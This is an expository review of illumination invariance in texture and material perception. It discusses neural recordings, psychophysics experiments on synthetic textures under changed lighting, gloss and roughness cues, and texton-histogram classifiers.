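An ideal matte surface looks equally bright from every viewing direction. Under light of strength 1, its brightness is its albedo (the fraction of light it reflects) times the cosine of the angle between the incoming light and the perpendicular to the surface. Surface A is uniformly grey, with an albedo of 0.5, and is folded into long ridges whose sides tilt 30 degrees to the left and right. Surface B is flat and painted with stripes of albedo 0.483 and 0.129, each as wide as one of A's sides appears to a camera directly in front.

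Under frontal light, both of A's facets are 30 degrees from facing the lamp, so each has a brightness of 0.5 × cos 30° = 0.433. When the lamp is at 45 degrees, one facet is 15 degrees from facing it and the other is 75 degrees, so their brightnesses are 0.5 × cos 15° = 0.483 and 0.5 × cos 75° = 0.129. Since B is flat, moving the lamp to 45 degrees multiplies all its brightnesses by cos 45°, or about 0.707. The ridges cast no shadows at this angle, and the calculation ignores light that bounces between facets. In the table, contrast is the standard deviation of the brightness divided by its mean.

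| Surface | Frontal light | Contrast | Light from 45 degrees | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, grey ridges | 0.433 and 0.433 | 0 | 0.483 and 0.129 | 0.58 |
| B, painted stripes | 0.483 and 0.129 | 0.58 | 0.342 and 0.091 | 0.58 |

Some single images do not determine the surface they show. The photograph of A under the side lamp is identical to the photograph of B under frontal light, so all their statistics match and every network responds to both in the same way. People who saw only the patch could not tell A from B either, though in a room they could move their heads or look for the lamp.

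The example also shows that whether a statistic is invariant to lighting depends on the surface. B's contrast is 0.58 at every lamp position, but A's contrast equals tan 30° times the tangent of the lamp's angle, so it is zero under frontal light and about 0.21 with the lamp at 20°. Someone who can move the lamp could therefore tell the surfaces apart by checking whether the stripes fade as the lamp moves to the front.

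Jacobs, Belhumeur and Basri (1998), in *Comparing images under variable illumination*, proved that for any two images, there is a matte object and a pair of lights that would produce both. Chen, Belhumeur and Jacobs (2000), in *In Search of Illumination Invariants*, concluded that if a function always gives an object the same value under different lights, it must also give any two images the same value, because both might show the same object. Such a function would be constant, and therefore useless for telling objects apart.

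These proofs rule out strict invariance for functions of a single image, but a measurement can still be reliable for the surfaces people actually encounter. An object that fits two arbitrary images may need an unusual combination of shape and paint, such as stripes that imitate ridges in side light, and few real surfaces are painted that way.

Both groups looked for measurements of this kind. Jacobs and colleagues divided one image by the other, point by point, and found that the result is simpler when both images show the same object. Dividing cancels the albedo and leaves only the effect of shape and lighting. For B, the frontal image divided by the side-lit one is 1.41 on both stripes, so the painted pattern disappears. For A, the same division gives 0.90 on one facet and about 3.35 on the other, so the two pictures would look like a poor match. *In Search of Illumination Invariants* instead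 examines the direction in which brightness changes fastest and reports that it is insensitive to the direction of the light. On A, brightness changes across the ridges whether the lamp is at the left or the right, but under frontal light it doesn't change at all.

Neither measurement is best for everything. Osadchy, Jacobs and Lindenbaum (2007), in *Surface Dependent Representations for Illumination Insensitive Image Comparison*, conclude that the right way to compare images across a change of light depends on the characteristics of the surface. This is a problem for a program that has to use the comparison to identify the surface. People have some of the same difficulty, and their judgements of roughness change with the light.

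### New samples and new lights

Texture models are invariant by construction to how detail is arranged, since synthetic textures made from one source have the same statistics but different arrangements. This is easy to mistake for the kind of invariance at issue here. Similarly, moving the camera along surface A leaves its contrast at 0.58, but moving the lamp changes it.

Neurons show a partial version of the same tolerance. In monkeys and people, signals from the eyes reach the cortex mainly through area V1, which passes them to the neighbouring area V2. In *Selectivity and tolerance for visual texture in macaque V2*, Ziemba, Freeman and colleagues (2016) recorded from 102 V1 neurons and 103 V2 neurons while anaesthetised monkeys faced synthetic textures, 15 made from the P-S statistics of each of 15 photographs. In an earlier analysis of the same recordings, they had found that V2 neurons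 respond more strongly to such textures than to noise with the same contrast at every scale and orientation, while V1 neurons do not.

For each neuron, they divided the variance of its firing rate between photographs by the variance between pictures made from the same photograph. A high ratio means the neuron responds to the statistics and not to the arrangement. The typical ratio was 0.40 in V1 and 0.63 in V2. V2 is therefore more tolerant than V1, but a ratio below 1 means the arrangement still affected the typical V2 neuron more than the statistics did. Only 29% of V2 neurons had a ratio above 1, compared with 16% in V1.

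The contrast was clearer in groups of neurons. Ziemba and colleagues used the responses of 40 neurons at a time to guess either which of 15 pictures made from one photograph the monkey was shown, or which of 15 photographs a new picture was made from. Random guessing would be right about 7% of the time in both tasks.

| Task | V1 | V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Which picture from one photograph | 65% | 46% |
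| Which photograph a new picture came from | 30% | 41% |

V2 did better in the second task partly because its neurons average over more of the picture. Each neuron responds to a limited region of the scene, called its receptive field, and these regions are about twice as wide in V2 as in V1. When the researchers matched the sizes and left out neurons sensitive to exact position, the scores for naming the photograph were 35% for V1 and 40% for V2, which was still a statistically significant gap. Differences between the photographs in the higher-order P-S statistics, such as the correlations between magnitudes, predicted where V2 did better (a correlation of 0.61), while differences in the second-order statistics predicted little of it (0.22).

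Later work supports the difference between V1 and V2. In *Neuronal and Behavioral Responses to Naturalistic Texture Images in Macaque Monkeys*, Ziemba, Goris and colleagues (2024) trained two monkeys to judge whether a picture was closer to a texture or to noise. Single neurons in both areas carried much less information than the monkeys' choices, but V2 neurons came closer. *Efficient coding of natural images in the mouse visual cortex* found that responses to each texture were more tightly grouped in the mouse's secondary visual area than in its V1, which made the textures easier to tell apart.

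None of this is evidence of tolerance to changes in lighting, because each set of 15 pictures in the 2016 study came from one photograph, so the lighting never varied within a set. Ziemba and colleagues call the property "tolerance to statistical resampling" and distinguish it from the more familiar tolerance to changes such as the position of a light source.

A more recent experiment, *Emergence of a contrast-invariant representation of naturalistic texture in macaque visual cortex* (2025), varied contrast, which a change of light can alter. The researchers recorded from V1, V2 and a later area, V4, in awake monkeys. They showed P-S textures and matching noise at seven contrasts and looked for a weighted sum of the responses at 32 recording sites that would separate texture from noise. The hard cases were pairs in which the noise had the higher contrast. They scored these by *d′*, the distance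 in standard deviations between the two sets of responses, which is negative when the sum ranks texture and noise in the wrong order.

| Readout | V1 | V2 | V4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to separate texture from noise | 1.2 | −0.79 | −0.25 |
| Same readout with the effect of contrast removed | 0.12 | 0.45 | 1.6 |

In V2 and V4, contrast affected responses so strongly that the first readout tended to call high-contrast noise a texture. V1 scored highest only because its readout often called low-contrast pictures textures, which happened to be correct in these pairs. After the researchers removed the part of each readout that followed contrast, V1's score fell almost to zero, V2's became weakly positive and V4's was good. So a weighted sum of V4 responses can recover the kind of texture, even though contrast changes the responses of individual sites.

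The method works because the sites differ. Suppose one site's response is *t* + *c*, where *t* depends on the texture and *c* on the contrast, and another's is *c* alone. Subtracting the second from the first leaves *t*. If both respond with *t* + *c*, no weighting can separate *t* from *c*. Consistent with this, the researchers found that variation in texture preference among the sites in a group best predicted success.

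Changing a picture's contrast alters it much less than moving a lamp does, because the pattern stays the same and only its strength changes. A readout that discounted contrast could respond the same way to surface A under lamps at 20 and 45 degrees, where the picture has the same stripes at contrasts of 0.21 and 0.58. Under frontal light there would be no stripes to detect, and under any other light the readout would still confuse A with B. On real bark, moving the lamp also changes which parts are bright and how far the shadows reach, so discounting contrast would correct for only part of the change.

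## Can people match synthetic textures when the light changes?

Moving a lamp changes more than a picture's contrast, so testing a texture model under changing light requires photographs of real surfaces. Balas and Conlin used 14 textures from the Amsterdam Library of Textures, a public collection of photographed materials. They converted two photographs of each texture to greyscale, one taken under diffuse overhead light and the other under strong light from the side. The lookalike for each texture was one of the other 13.

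They ran P-S synthesis on each photograph separately. Bark lit from above and bark lit from the side therefore produced different synthetic textures, which shared only what the two photographs' statistics shared. The model measured correlations over a neighbourhood of 21 pixels instead of the usual seven, so it used more than the standard 710 statistics. Adding scales or orientations made no obvious difference to texture quality.

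The sample appeared briefly, and the screen then went blank for half a second. The two test patches then appeared and stayed on screen until the observer chose one. Some trials used photographs and others used synthetic textures. Three groups of observers did different versions of the task.

| Experiment | Light | Photographs | Synthetic textures | Cost of synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: same part of the surface | Same | 97.2% | 92.8% | 4.4 points |
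| 1: same part of the surface | Changed | 91.5% | 70.1% | 21.4 points |
| 2: brightness and spectra matched | Changed | 82.8% | 64.6% | 18.2 points |
| 3: separate, rotated patches | Same | 96% | 89% | 7 points |
| 3: separate, rotated patches | Changed | 92% | 63% | 29 points |

### The extra cost when the light changes

In the first experiment, observers scored 4.4 points lower with synthetic textures when the light stayed the same and 21.4 points lower when it changed. The effect of synthesis therefore depended on lighting, which is called an interaction. The 17-point difference between the two effects was much too large to attribute to chance variation among the observers (p < 0.001).

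One possible explanation for the extra difficulty is that the P-S model doesn't match the whole brightness distribution. People might match photographs across lights using some simple property of brightness or contrast that synthesis distorts. In *Low-level contrast statistics are diagnostic of invariance of natural textures*, Groen, Ghebreab and colleagues (2012) found that the contrast statistics of some materials vary substantially with lighting and orientation, while those of others stay fairly constant. Contrast alone could be a good guide for matching the more constant materials.

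Balas and Conlin therefore gave 13 new observers patches with the same mean brightness and average power spectrum, and tested them only with changed light. Accuracy was lower than before for both photographs and synthetic textures, so brightness and contrast had probably helped. But observers still scored 82.8% on the photographs, 18 points higher than on the synthetic textures. That is a good score for telling apart lookalikes that no longer differ in overall brightness or contrast.

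Shared details were a more serious problem. In the first two experiments, observers could look for the same pit in both photographs but not in both synthetic textures. They might therefore have done better with photographs because they recognised small objects, which has little to do with texture.

The third experiment removed this cue by using separate patches and turning both test patches. Accuracy with photographs under changed light was still 92%, and the gap grew to 29 points. Both figures should have fallen if people had been relying on particular pits. Changing the light lowered accuracy by 26 points for synthetic textures but by only four points for photographs, and the four-point drop was statistically marginal after correction for multiple tests.

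This experiment also has a better baseline, because even when the light stayed the same, observers had to recognise a new patch of the texture instead of an identical picture. They still scored 89% with synthetic textures. Rotating the test patches changes their P-S statistics, which record orientation, but Balas and Conlin rotated them in both lighting conditions, so rotation alone can't explain the extra drop in accuracy when the light changed.

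### Could a ceiling effect explain it?

People scored 97.2% with photographs in the same light, close to the maximum of 100%. Near the top of the scale, a substantial loss of information may lower accuracy by only a few points, while the same loss would lower it by many more in the middle. The drop in accuracy from photographs to synthetic textures might therefore look larger under changed light just because the task was harder.

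One way to check is to convert the percentages to z-scores. A proportion's z-score is the point on a standard normal distribution below which that proportion of the distribution lies, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The conversion stretches the top of the scale, so going from 97% to 99% counts for about as much as going from 50% to 67%. Balas and Conlin did not report z-scores, so the drops in performance given below come from converting their published averages and have not been tested for significance.

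| Experiment | Cost in z-scores, same light | Cost in z-scores, changed light |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| 2 | Not tested | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 1.07 |

The interaction remains in z-scores, but it is smaller. The drop in performance from synthesis was four or five times as large when the light changed if measured in percentage points, and about twice as large if measured in z-scores.

The conversion assumes that an attentive observer could get every trial right. Real observers, answering hundreds of trials as quickly as they can, will sometimes look away or press the wrong key. Suppose that they guessed on 4% of trials. Half of those guesses would be right, so the highest possible score would be 98%, and the accuracy *p* on the remaining trials can be recovered from the observed accuracy *q*:

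*p* = (*q* − 0.02)/0.96.

With this correction, the two drops in performance in the first experiment become 0.79 and 0.94, so most of the extra drop disappears. In the third experiment they become 0.72 and 1.19, and the difference would disappear only if observers guessed on more than 7% of trials. The first experiment is much weaker evidence than its tiny p-value suggests, and the evidence for an extra drop comes mostly from the third.

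The z-scores also weaken the evidence from the second experiment. Balas and Conlin point out that its 18-point deficit for synthetic textures is close to the earlier 21, although they add that the lower overall accuracy makes the comparison less straightforward. On the z scale, the deficit fell by about a third, to 0.57, which isn't much more than the first group's deficit of 0.45 in constant light. Because the second group never did the task in constant light, we can't tell how much of the 0.57 is due to lighting. Differences in brightness and contrast might explain part of the extra deficit in the first experiment when the light changed.

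Response times give some further support. In the third experiment, observers took longer to answer correctly with synthetic textures than with photographs when the light changed, but not when it stayed the same. The first experiment showed no such interaction in response times. Times for correct answers are also hard to interpret when accuracy is only 63%. If people either know the answer or guess, they know it on 26% of trials and guess correctly on another 37%, so more than half of their correct answers are guesses.

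### Limits of the experiments

The third experiment shows fairly convincingly that something in photographs, missing from the P-S textures, helps people match surfaces across these two lights. It provides less evidence about what that is.

People might match textures by using shadows and highlights to work out roughly where the lamp is and allowing for it, rather than by relying on a feature that stays the same when the light changes. Synthesis could then harm their performance by disrupting the evidence about the lamp, even if it preserved everything in the picture that depends only on the surface. Balas and Conlin mention earlier work suggesting that the size and distinctness of highlights affect how glossy and bumpy a surface looks. They suggest that people may need to pick out such highlights as separate features before using them, which pooled statistics would not do.

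The model might also distort the two lighting conditions in different ways. For example, it might reproduce bark well under diffuse light but break up the long shadows cast by a side lamp. Two side-lit synthetic patches would still match each other because they share that flaw, but a side-lit patch would be harder to match to a diffusely lit one. The P-S statistics would still have failed, but poor performance on the lighting task would reflect their failure to reproduce the appearance of side-lit surfaces.

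A related problem affects the baseline in the third experiment. Balas and Conlin don't mention making more than one synthetic texture from each photograph. If they made only one, both patches in the same-light condition came from one run of the synthesis program, while those in the changed-light condition came from two. Each run starts from different noise and stops before the match is perfect, so patches from the same run may share accidental features, such as slightly uneven brightness. That would make the same-light condition easier for a reason unrelated to light. A better baseline would compare patches from two separate syntheses of the same photograph.

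The written procedure also doesn't specify how the wrong choice was lit when the light changed. The wrong choice was a lookalike, so if it had the same lighting as the sample, it would have been a strong distraction, especially in synthetic textures that preserved the lighting better than the material. Observers would have had no reason based on lighting to prefer either choice if both were lit the same way.

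The experiments used only 14 textures, in seven pairs if each lookalike had just one partner. The statistical tests assess whether the results would hold for other observers, but not for other textures. A large drop in performance on two or three pairs could account for much of the average drop, and only an analysis by texture could rule that out.

Changing the scale or viewpoint of a surface might also make synthetic textures harder to match, by as much as changing the light does. If so, the P-S statistics would lack information that people need to generalise over almost any change, not just changes in lighting. Balas and Conlin suggest testing both scale and viewpoint.

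Balas and Conlin's observers could look straight at the test patches for as long as they liked. Wallis and colleagues found that P-S textures pass for photographs far more often when people see them briefly and away from the centre of gaze. The extra difficulty of matching synthetic textures might shrink or disappear under those conditions, because observers can't use the information the model leaves out if they can't see it. Balas and Conlin say their results don't cover peripheral vision.

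### Recognising materials

In other experiments, people had to recognise what a synthetic texture was made from. These experiments test whether the P-S statistics are enough for a task in which appearance varies a lot, though they don't isolate the effect of lighting.

In *Peripheral material perception*, Keshvari and Wijntjes (2024) used 300 greyscale close-ups of stone, water, wood, fabric, foliage and leather. Five observers named the material correctly in 88% of the photographs. Eleven others saw P-S textures made from the photographs and named the original material correctly 40% of the time, where guessing would give 17%. The researchers chose photographs that varied in lighting, viewpoint, scale and shape. They argue that a collection photographed under restricted conditions could make texture look sufficient for recognising materials when it isn't. Balas and Conlin's collection was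 much more restricted, and the P-S textures were insufficient even there.

Synthesis can remove useful shape cues. One synthetic version lost the long vertical folds that identified the material in the photograph as fabric. But removing shape sometimes helped. For some pictures, including a wooden statue of a child and a leather football, more people named the material correctly from the synthetic texture than from the photograph seen in peripheral vision. A statue's shape is little help in telling whether it is wood or stone, and it can distract from the grain.

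Keshvari and Wijntjes also tested phase-scrambled pictures online. These keep the contrast at every scale and orientation but shuffle the positions of the patterns, so edges and objects disappear. People named the material correctly in 45% of them, compared with 36% of the P-S textures, even though P-S textures preserve most of the same contrast information and a good deal more. Some of the additional structure was presumably misleading, because synthesis can rearrange fragments of one material into something that looks like another. Naming accuracy is therefore an imperfect measure of missing information, since it also depends on how people interpret the texture.

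Balas (2017), in *Children's use of visual summary statistics for material categorization*, found further evidence that interpretation matters. He showed adults and children aged five to ten colour pictures of metal, stone, water and wood. In one experiment, 60 people named the material. In another, 60 others chose which of two pictures showed the same material as a third. When synthetic textures replaced photographs, accuracy averaged over all ages fell from 89% to 65% for naming and from 88% to 67% for matching.

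The youngest children were much worse than adults at naming synthetic metal and wood. But when they only had to match synthetic textures, they scored 64% and adults scored 70%, which wasn't a significant difference. Balas concludes that young children can compare these statistics about as well as adults but haven't fully learned which statistics go with which material. Adults matching synthetic bark across two lights may also not have learned how to use the statistics, since nobody has experience of how synthetic bark changes when a lamp moves. Training them with feedback might reduce the extra drop in performance, which would show that the P-S statistics contain more usable information than Balas and Conlin's observers got from them.

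Balas describes his result as a sort of "existence proof" for useful information beyond the P-S statistics. He adds that it gives no insight into what that information is, because the model leaves too many features unmatched. Balas and Conlin's experiments have the same limitation.

Synthesis also reduces accuracy much more for some materials than for others. In Balas's matching experiment, accuracy fell from 83% to 71% for stone, from 88% to 61% for metal and from 95% to 68% for water. Balas and Greene (2023), in *The role of texture summary statistics in material recognition*, repeated the naming task with black-and-white versions of photographs. People recognised all four materials about equally well from the originals, but with the synthetic versions they did best on stone and fell almost to chance on water.

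Water and metal are often glossy, and whether a bright spot looks like a highlight depends partly on where it lies relative to the shape of the surface. Balas and Greene predicted that synthesis would cause more problems for glossy materials for this reason, but metal and wood gave similar results in their experiment. *Perceiving the representative surface color of real-world materials* offers more direct evidence about gloss. People rated P-S versions of photographs as less glossy than the originals. They also rated them as softer-looking less often and as having less variation in depth. The differences were larger for softness and depth than for gloss, so misplaced highlights are probably only part of the problem.

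If the extra loss in performance in the lighting experiments varies between materials as much as the loss in naming does, a collection with more stone and less metal might have produced a much smaller average. Lighting could add to the variation, because a side lamp changes the appearance of a deeply ridged surface far more than that of a smooth one.

### What the result means for other statistics

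The P-S statistics are evidently not sufficient for matching surfaces across these lights as well as people do from photographs, but they do preserve some information that helps to identify a surface under both lights. In the third experiment, people scored 63% with synthetic textures under changed light (95% confidence interval 56% to 71%), which is better than guessing. Baumgartner and Gegenfurtner (2016), in *Image Statistics and the Representation of Material Properties in the Visual Cortex*, likewise found that a classifier could use P-S statistics to distinguish rough materials from smooth ones, although simpler measurements of contrast at different scales worked even better.

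Balas and Conlin suggest trying other features or more complex correlations between the same ones. But testing more models could never show that every possible set of statistics fails, because a set large enough to specify the whole picture would let people match synthetic textures as well as they match photographs.

The Gram-matrix model is the obvious one to test next, because its textures were harder to tell from photographs when people could inspect them. There seems to be no published version of the lighting experiment that uses Gram-matrix textures, changes the viewpoint, or uses other lights, and no direct replication with P-S textures, although a limited search could have missed one.

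A good score with Gram-matrix textures would be hard to interpret, because people might match the textures across lights only because the program has nearly copied the two photographs. A 256 × 256 greyscale picture has just 65,536 pixel values, far fewer than the model's statistics. Using larger pictures, like the 393,216-pixel ones in Balas and Conlin's third experiment, would reduce this risk, as would using Gatys and colleagues' compressed version of the model. If people then matched the synthetic textures across lights as well as they matched photographs, copying would be a much less likely explanation.

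## What image statistics reveal about a surface when the light changes

Balas and Conlin tested the P-S statistics as a group. Other researchers have started from a single property, such as gloss or roughness, and looked for one or two statistics that people might use to judge it. This makes it easier to predict the effect of a change in light and compare the prediction with the mistakes people make.

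### Skewness and gloss

Motoyoshi, Nishida and colleagues (2007), in *Image statistics and the perception of surface qualities*, proposed that people judge gloss partly from the skewness of an image's brightness values. With *m* for the mean brightness, *SD* for the standard deviation and *N* for the number of pixels,

skewness = (1/*N*) Σ (*I(x)* − *m*)³ / *SD*³.

Four pixels with values 1, 1, 1 and 5 have a mean of 2 and a skewness of about 1.15, while the values 5, 5, 5 and 1 give a skewness of about −1.15. A dark, shiny surface resembles the first case because it is mostly dark with a few very bright highlights. Doubling the lamp's strength doubles both the deviations from the mean and the standard deviation, so skewness stays the same, but moving the lamp can change it.

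The researchers made 24 stucco panels by hand, with six shades of grey and four levels of gloss, and photographed them under three slightly different natural lights. They equalised the average brightness of the photographs, then had six observers (two of them authors) rate how light and how glossy each surface looked. Surfaces with positively skewed images looked darker and glossier. To test whether skewness was responsible, the researchers altered the brightness values of single photographs to vary the skewness from −1.5 to 1.5. Higher skewness again made the surfaces look darker and glossier, whatever the mean and standard deviation.

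Motoyoshi and colleagues also had observers stare for 100 seconds at two fields of blurry spots, one with positive skewness and one with negative. Afterwards, stucco looked lighter and less glossy where the positive field had been than where the negative field had been. They took this as a sign that the visual system measures something like skewness, perhaps by comparing the pooled activity of cells that respond to bright spots with that of cells that respond to dark ones.

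Motoyoshi and colleagues showed in a control experiment that skewness isn't enough to make a surface look glossy. When they scrambled the positions of the patterns in a photograph but kept its skewness, observers gave almost the same lightness ratings as before, but very low gloss ratings. The bright spots now looked like dust or snowflakes. The researchers accepted that judging gloss may also require analyzing how the image is arranged.

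In their 2009 reply to the stucco experiments, Barton Anderson and Juno Kim focused on where highlights fall. A highlight is a blurred reflection of the lamp, so it can appear only where the surface faces about halfway between the lamp and the viewer. Its position is therefore tied to the shading around it. On a ridge, for example, it runs along the ridge. Anderson and Kim kept the matte shading and rotated or shifted the highlights. This hardly changed the skewness, but the surface stopped looking glossy, and the displaced highlights looked more like pale marks on a matte surface. They also showed glossy surfaces whose images had negative skewness. In their view, the original correlation between skewness and gloss arose because the stucco experiments covered only a narrow range of shapes, materials and lights.

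If they are right, a person or program that judged gloss by skewness would be using a shortcut that would work for stucco in ordinary daylight but fail for other surfaces or in other lighting.

The aftereffect has also become harder to interpret. In 2010, Kim and Anderson repeated the adaptation experiments of Motoyoshi and colleagues and again found an aftereffect in gloss, but no consistent one in lightness. Kim, Tan and Chowdhury (2016), in *Image Statistics and the Fine Lines of Material Perception*, had people adapt to positive or negative skewness separately, and both made surfaces look less glossy. If the visual system measured skewness, the two should have had opposite effects. Staring at thin contours that followed the edges of the highlights also reduced perceived gloss, and did so more than staring at the same contours rotated by 90 degrees.

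Skewness may still carry some information about gloss. Wiebel, Toscani and Gegenfurtner (2015), in *Statistical correlates of perceived gloss in natural images*, found that the two correlate in photographs of natural surfaces, at least under some conditions. But the P-S model matches the skewness of its source, and people still rate its synthetic textures as less glossy than the originals. The evidence is much more consistent with skewness often accompanying gloss than with skewness making a surface look glossy.

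### Mistakes about gloss

People don't judge gloss well under every light, even if they look for properly placed highlights. In *The Perception and Misperception of Specular Surface Reflectance*, Marlow, Kim and Anderson (2012) found that the apparent gloss of one material depends on both the shape of the surface and the light around it. The two interact, so the effect of changing the shape depends on the light. The size, contrast, sharpness and apparent depth of the reflections still predicted people's judgements well, but these properties depend on the light and the shape of the surface as well as the material.

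A fairly small change in lighting can make people misjudge gloss. Wendt and Faul (2017), in *Increasing the Complexity of the Illumination May Reduce Gloss Constancy*, lit a computer-generated object with three small lamps and varied the distances between them. Observers adjusted the smoothness of a second object, lit by one lamp, until it looked equally glossy. When the three highlights overlapped so much that they looked like one, observers underestimated the gloss, plausibly because the merged highlights resembled the single broad, blurred highlight that a rougher material would produce under one lamp.

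*Color and gloss constancy under diverse lighting environments* (Morimoto, Akbarinia and colleagues, 2023) used a much wider range of lights and shapes. Ten people adjusted the colour and gloss of one object until it seemed to be made of the same material as another object in different light. They matched hue accurately, except under one unusually coloured light. They were worse at matching lightness and the strength of the colour, and their gloss matches were particularly poor. The contrast of the reflections explained only part of the gloss errors, so Marlow and colleagues' other three properties, or something else, must matter too. Different observers tended to make the same errors, which would be unlikely if they were guessing or careless.

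### Roughness and pseudocues

People make similar mistakes about roughness. *Cues and Pseudocues in Texture and Shape Perception*, by Landy, Ho and colleagues, describes an experiment that Ho, Landy and Maloney published in 2006. They built each surface on a computer from a 20 by 20 grid of points and moved every point a random distance towards or away from the viewer. They defined roughness as the range of these distances. A lamp to the left lit the surface at 50, 60 or 70 degrees to its plane, so the light at 50 degrees was the most glancing and cast the most shadow. The observers saw a separate image with each eye, which gave them good information about depth.

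On each trial, an observer saw two surfaces in turn, lit from different angles, and chose the rougher one. The computer varied the roughness of one surface to find the point at which the observer chose each equally often. An observer whose judgements were invariant to lighting would do so when the two surfaces were physically equally rough. For nearly all of the seven observers and pairs of lamp positions, however, the two surfaces looked equally rough when the one under the more glancing lamp was physically smoother.

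Landy and colleagues call the amount of shadow a pseudocue, a measurement that changes with the property being judged but also with irrelevant conditions. If the lamp never moved, more shadow would reliably mean a rougher surface. A pseudocue differs from an ordinary cue in degree, depending on how well the observer can allow for the conditions. Someone who knew the angle of the lamp could correct for it and use shadow to judge roughness.

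The researchers tried to make this correction easier by adding matte and glossy objects whose shadows and highlights showed where the lamp was, but this made almost no difference. In a later experiment, they kept the lamp still and moved the viewpoint. Most of the four observers judged surfaces to be rougher from viewpoints that showed more shadow.

To test the explanation, Landy and colleagues modelled perceived roughness as a weighted sum. With shadow as the only pseudocue, this would be

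*R* = *w_d* *D* + *w_p* *P*,

where *D* is the true range of depth, which the two eyes' images reveal, *P* is the percentage of the image in shadow, and *w_d* and *w_p* are weights. When two surfaces look equally rough, their values of *R* are equal, which gives

*D* − *D′* = (*w_p*/*w_d*) (*P′* − *P*).

Suppose the ratio of the weights is 0.1 centimetres per percentage point, and the first surface is 10% in shadow while the second is 15%. The second will then look as rough as the first when its range of depth is half a centimetre smaller. An observer who ignored shadow would have a *w_p* of zero and make no error.

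The full model had four pseudocues: the amount of shadow, the mean and standard deviation of brightness outside the shadows, and a measure of contrast. Together they explained 33% to 82% of the variance in the matches, depending on the observer. This is good evidence that something in the image that changes with the lamp's position affects people's judgements. It is weaker evidence for any particular pseudocue, because all four change when the lamp moves and there were only three lamp positions.

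Shadow also provides information about the lamp. *Estimating the Illumination Direction From Three-Dimensional Texture of Brownian Surfaces* reports that people can estimate a lamp's height from a picture of a rough surface, and suggests the fraction in shadow and the median brightness as likely cues. But the picture alone cannot fully separate the height of the lamp from the height of the relief, since shallow relief under a low lamp can resemble deep relief under a high one. People who use the same shadows to judge both will sometimes misjudge at least one.

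Pseudocues can also be learned. In another experiment that Landy and colleagues describe, 12 people judged the depth of a single bump that cast a shadow. Before training, half of them judged the bump to be deeper when a lower lamp lengthened its shadow. All 12 then trained with a device that let them feel the bump while they looked at it, but the researchers had programmed the felt depth to follow the size of the shadow instead of the true depth. Afterwards, five people relied on the shadow significantly more, even when they judged by sight alone, while the other seven showed no significant change. In those five, a correlation in recent experience had strengthened a rule that fails when the lamp moves, which is similar to how networks acquire shortcuts.

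### What a model of human vision should get wrong

These errors are compatible with the 92% that Balas and Conlin's observers scored when they matched photographs across two lights, because recognising a surface requires only tolerance. A side lamp could make bark look considerably rougher without making it look like any of the other surfaces on offer. Judging the bark's roughness correctly requires a response that stays the same when the light changes, but people's responses shift.

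People's judgments of roughness are only partly invariant to lighting, so a model of human vision should reproduce their errors as well as their correct judgments. A program whose roughness estimates never changed with the light might be ideal for inspecting sandpaper, but it would be a poor model of human vision. Errors are also more useful than correct judgments for choosing between models, because any accurate model will agree with people when they are right, but few will be wrong about the same images, in the same direction and by the same amount.

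Storrs, Anderson and Fleming (2021) applied this standard in *Unsupervised learning predicts human perception and misperception of gloss*. They trained networks to model the structure of computer-generated pictures of glossy and matte surfaces, without labels for which were which. A weighted sum of a network's internal responses predicted people's gloss judgements better than the true gloss did, including errors caused by particular combinations of shape and light. Networks trained to estimate the true gloss predicted people's judgements less well.

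### Classifiers that compare histograms

Engineers who build texture classifiers usually want correct answers, whether or not people would give the same ones. Before deep networks became dominant, the standard approach was to apply filters to a photograph and pool their responses, much as the P-S model does. *Deep Filter Banks for Texture Recognition, Description, and Segmentation* (Cimpoi, Maji and colleagues, 2016) traces an influential version to Thomas Leung and Jitendra Malik, who sorted filter responses into clusters and counted how many fell into each. Manik Varma and Andrew Zisserman developed a simpler classifier of this kind that identifies a surface from a single photograph.

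The classifier first adjusts each greyscale photograph to a standard mean and contrast, then applies 38 filters. Of these, 36 respond to edges or bars, each at one of three scales and six orientations. For edges and for bars at each scale, the classifier keeps only the strongest response across the six orientations. Together with the responses of the other two filters, this gives eight numbers for every pixel, which change little when the surface is rotated.

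During training, a clustering program groups these sets of eight numbers and finds a typical example of each group, called a texton. One texton might correspond to a thin dark line and another to a flat area. Varma and Zisserman found ten or more textons for each material and put them all into one dictionary. The classifier labels each pixel of a photograph with the nearest texton and counts the labels to produce a histogram, which is a list of summary statistics.

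The classifier stores one histogram for every training photograph. To name a new photograph, it computes the histogram *h*, measures its distance from each stored histogram *k*, and gives the material of the nearest. The distance is

χ²(*h*, *k*) = ½ Σ (*h_i* − *k_i*)² / (*h_i* + *k_i*),

where the sum runs over the textons. Suppose there are only three textons, and the new photograph has them in proportions of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A stored photograph of bark with 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 is at a distance of 0.02, and one of gravel with 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 is at 0.06, so the classifier answers "bark".

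The classifier is a plain example of surface matching. Its design gives it some invariance to overall brightness, contrast and rotation, but not to the direction of the light. It relies on stored photographs when the light direction changes.

### Stored lights and new samples

Varma and Zisserman tested the classifier on the Columbia-Utrecht collection (CUReT), which contains 61 materials photographed under many viewing and lighting directions. They used 92 photographs of each material, storing 46 and testing on the rest. The classifier named about 97% of the test photographs correctly, while guessing would give less than 2%.

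The test photographs showed the same physical samples as the stored ones, under lights and from viewpoints that fell among those already stored. Zhenhua Guo and co-workers later ran the same kind of classifier with fewer stored photographs, and its accuracy fell from about 98% with 46 per material to about 83% with six. If its histograms had been invariant to light and viewpoint, one stored photograph per material would have been enough. They do tolerate a good deal of change in light and viewpoint, since six photographs can't come close to representing all the conditions in the collection.

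These figures don't separate the effect of light from that of viewpoint, because both vary across the collection. Measuring the effect of light alone would require keeping the viewpoint fixed, storing photographs lit from one range of directions, and testing on photographs lit from another. Splitting the photographs randomly into stored and test sets makes the task easier, because most test photographs will have a close neighbour among the stored ones.

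CUReT contains only one sample of each material, so a classifier can succeed by recognising one piece of sandpaper without learning anything about sandpaper in general. Eric Hayman and co-workers tested this in 2004 by photographing new samples of ten of the materials. Classifiers trained on CUReT could not recognise the new samples with acceptable accuracy. However, the new photographs were taken with a different camera and set-up, which may explain some of the failure.

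The KTH-TIPS2 collection allows a cleaner comparison. It contains four samples of each of 11 materials, all photographed in one laboratory at several distances, poses and lighting conditions. In 2005, Barbara Caputo and co-workers trained classifiers on some samples and tested them on the others. They found the task hard, and the choice of texture statistics made surprisingly little difference. Replacing the nearest-match rule with a better-chosen readout helped much more. As with the bark and gravel that differed in grain and shadow, the statistics contained useful information that plain distances between them didn't reveal.

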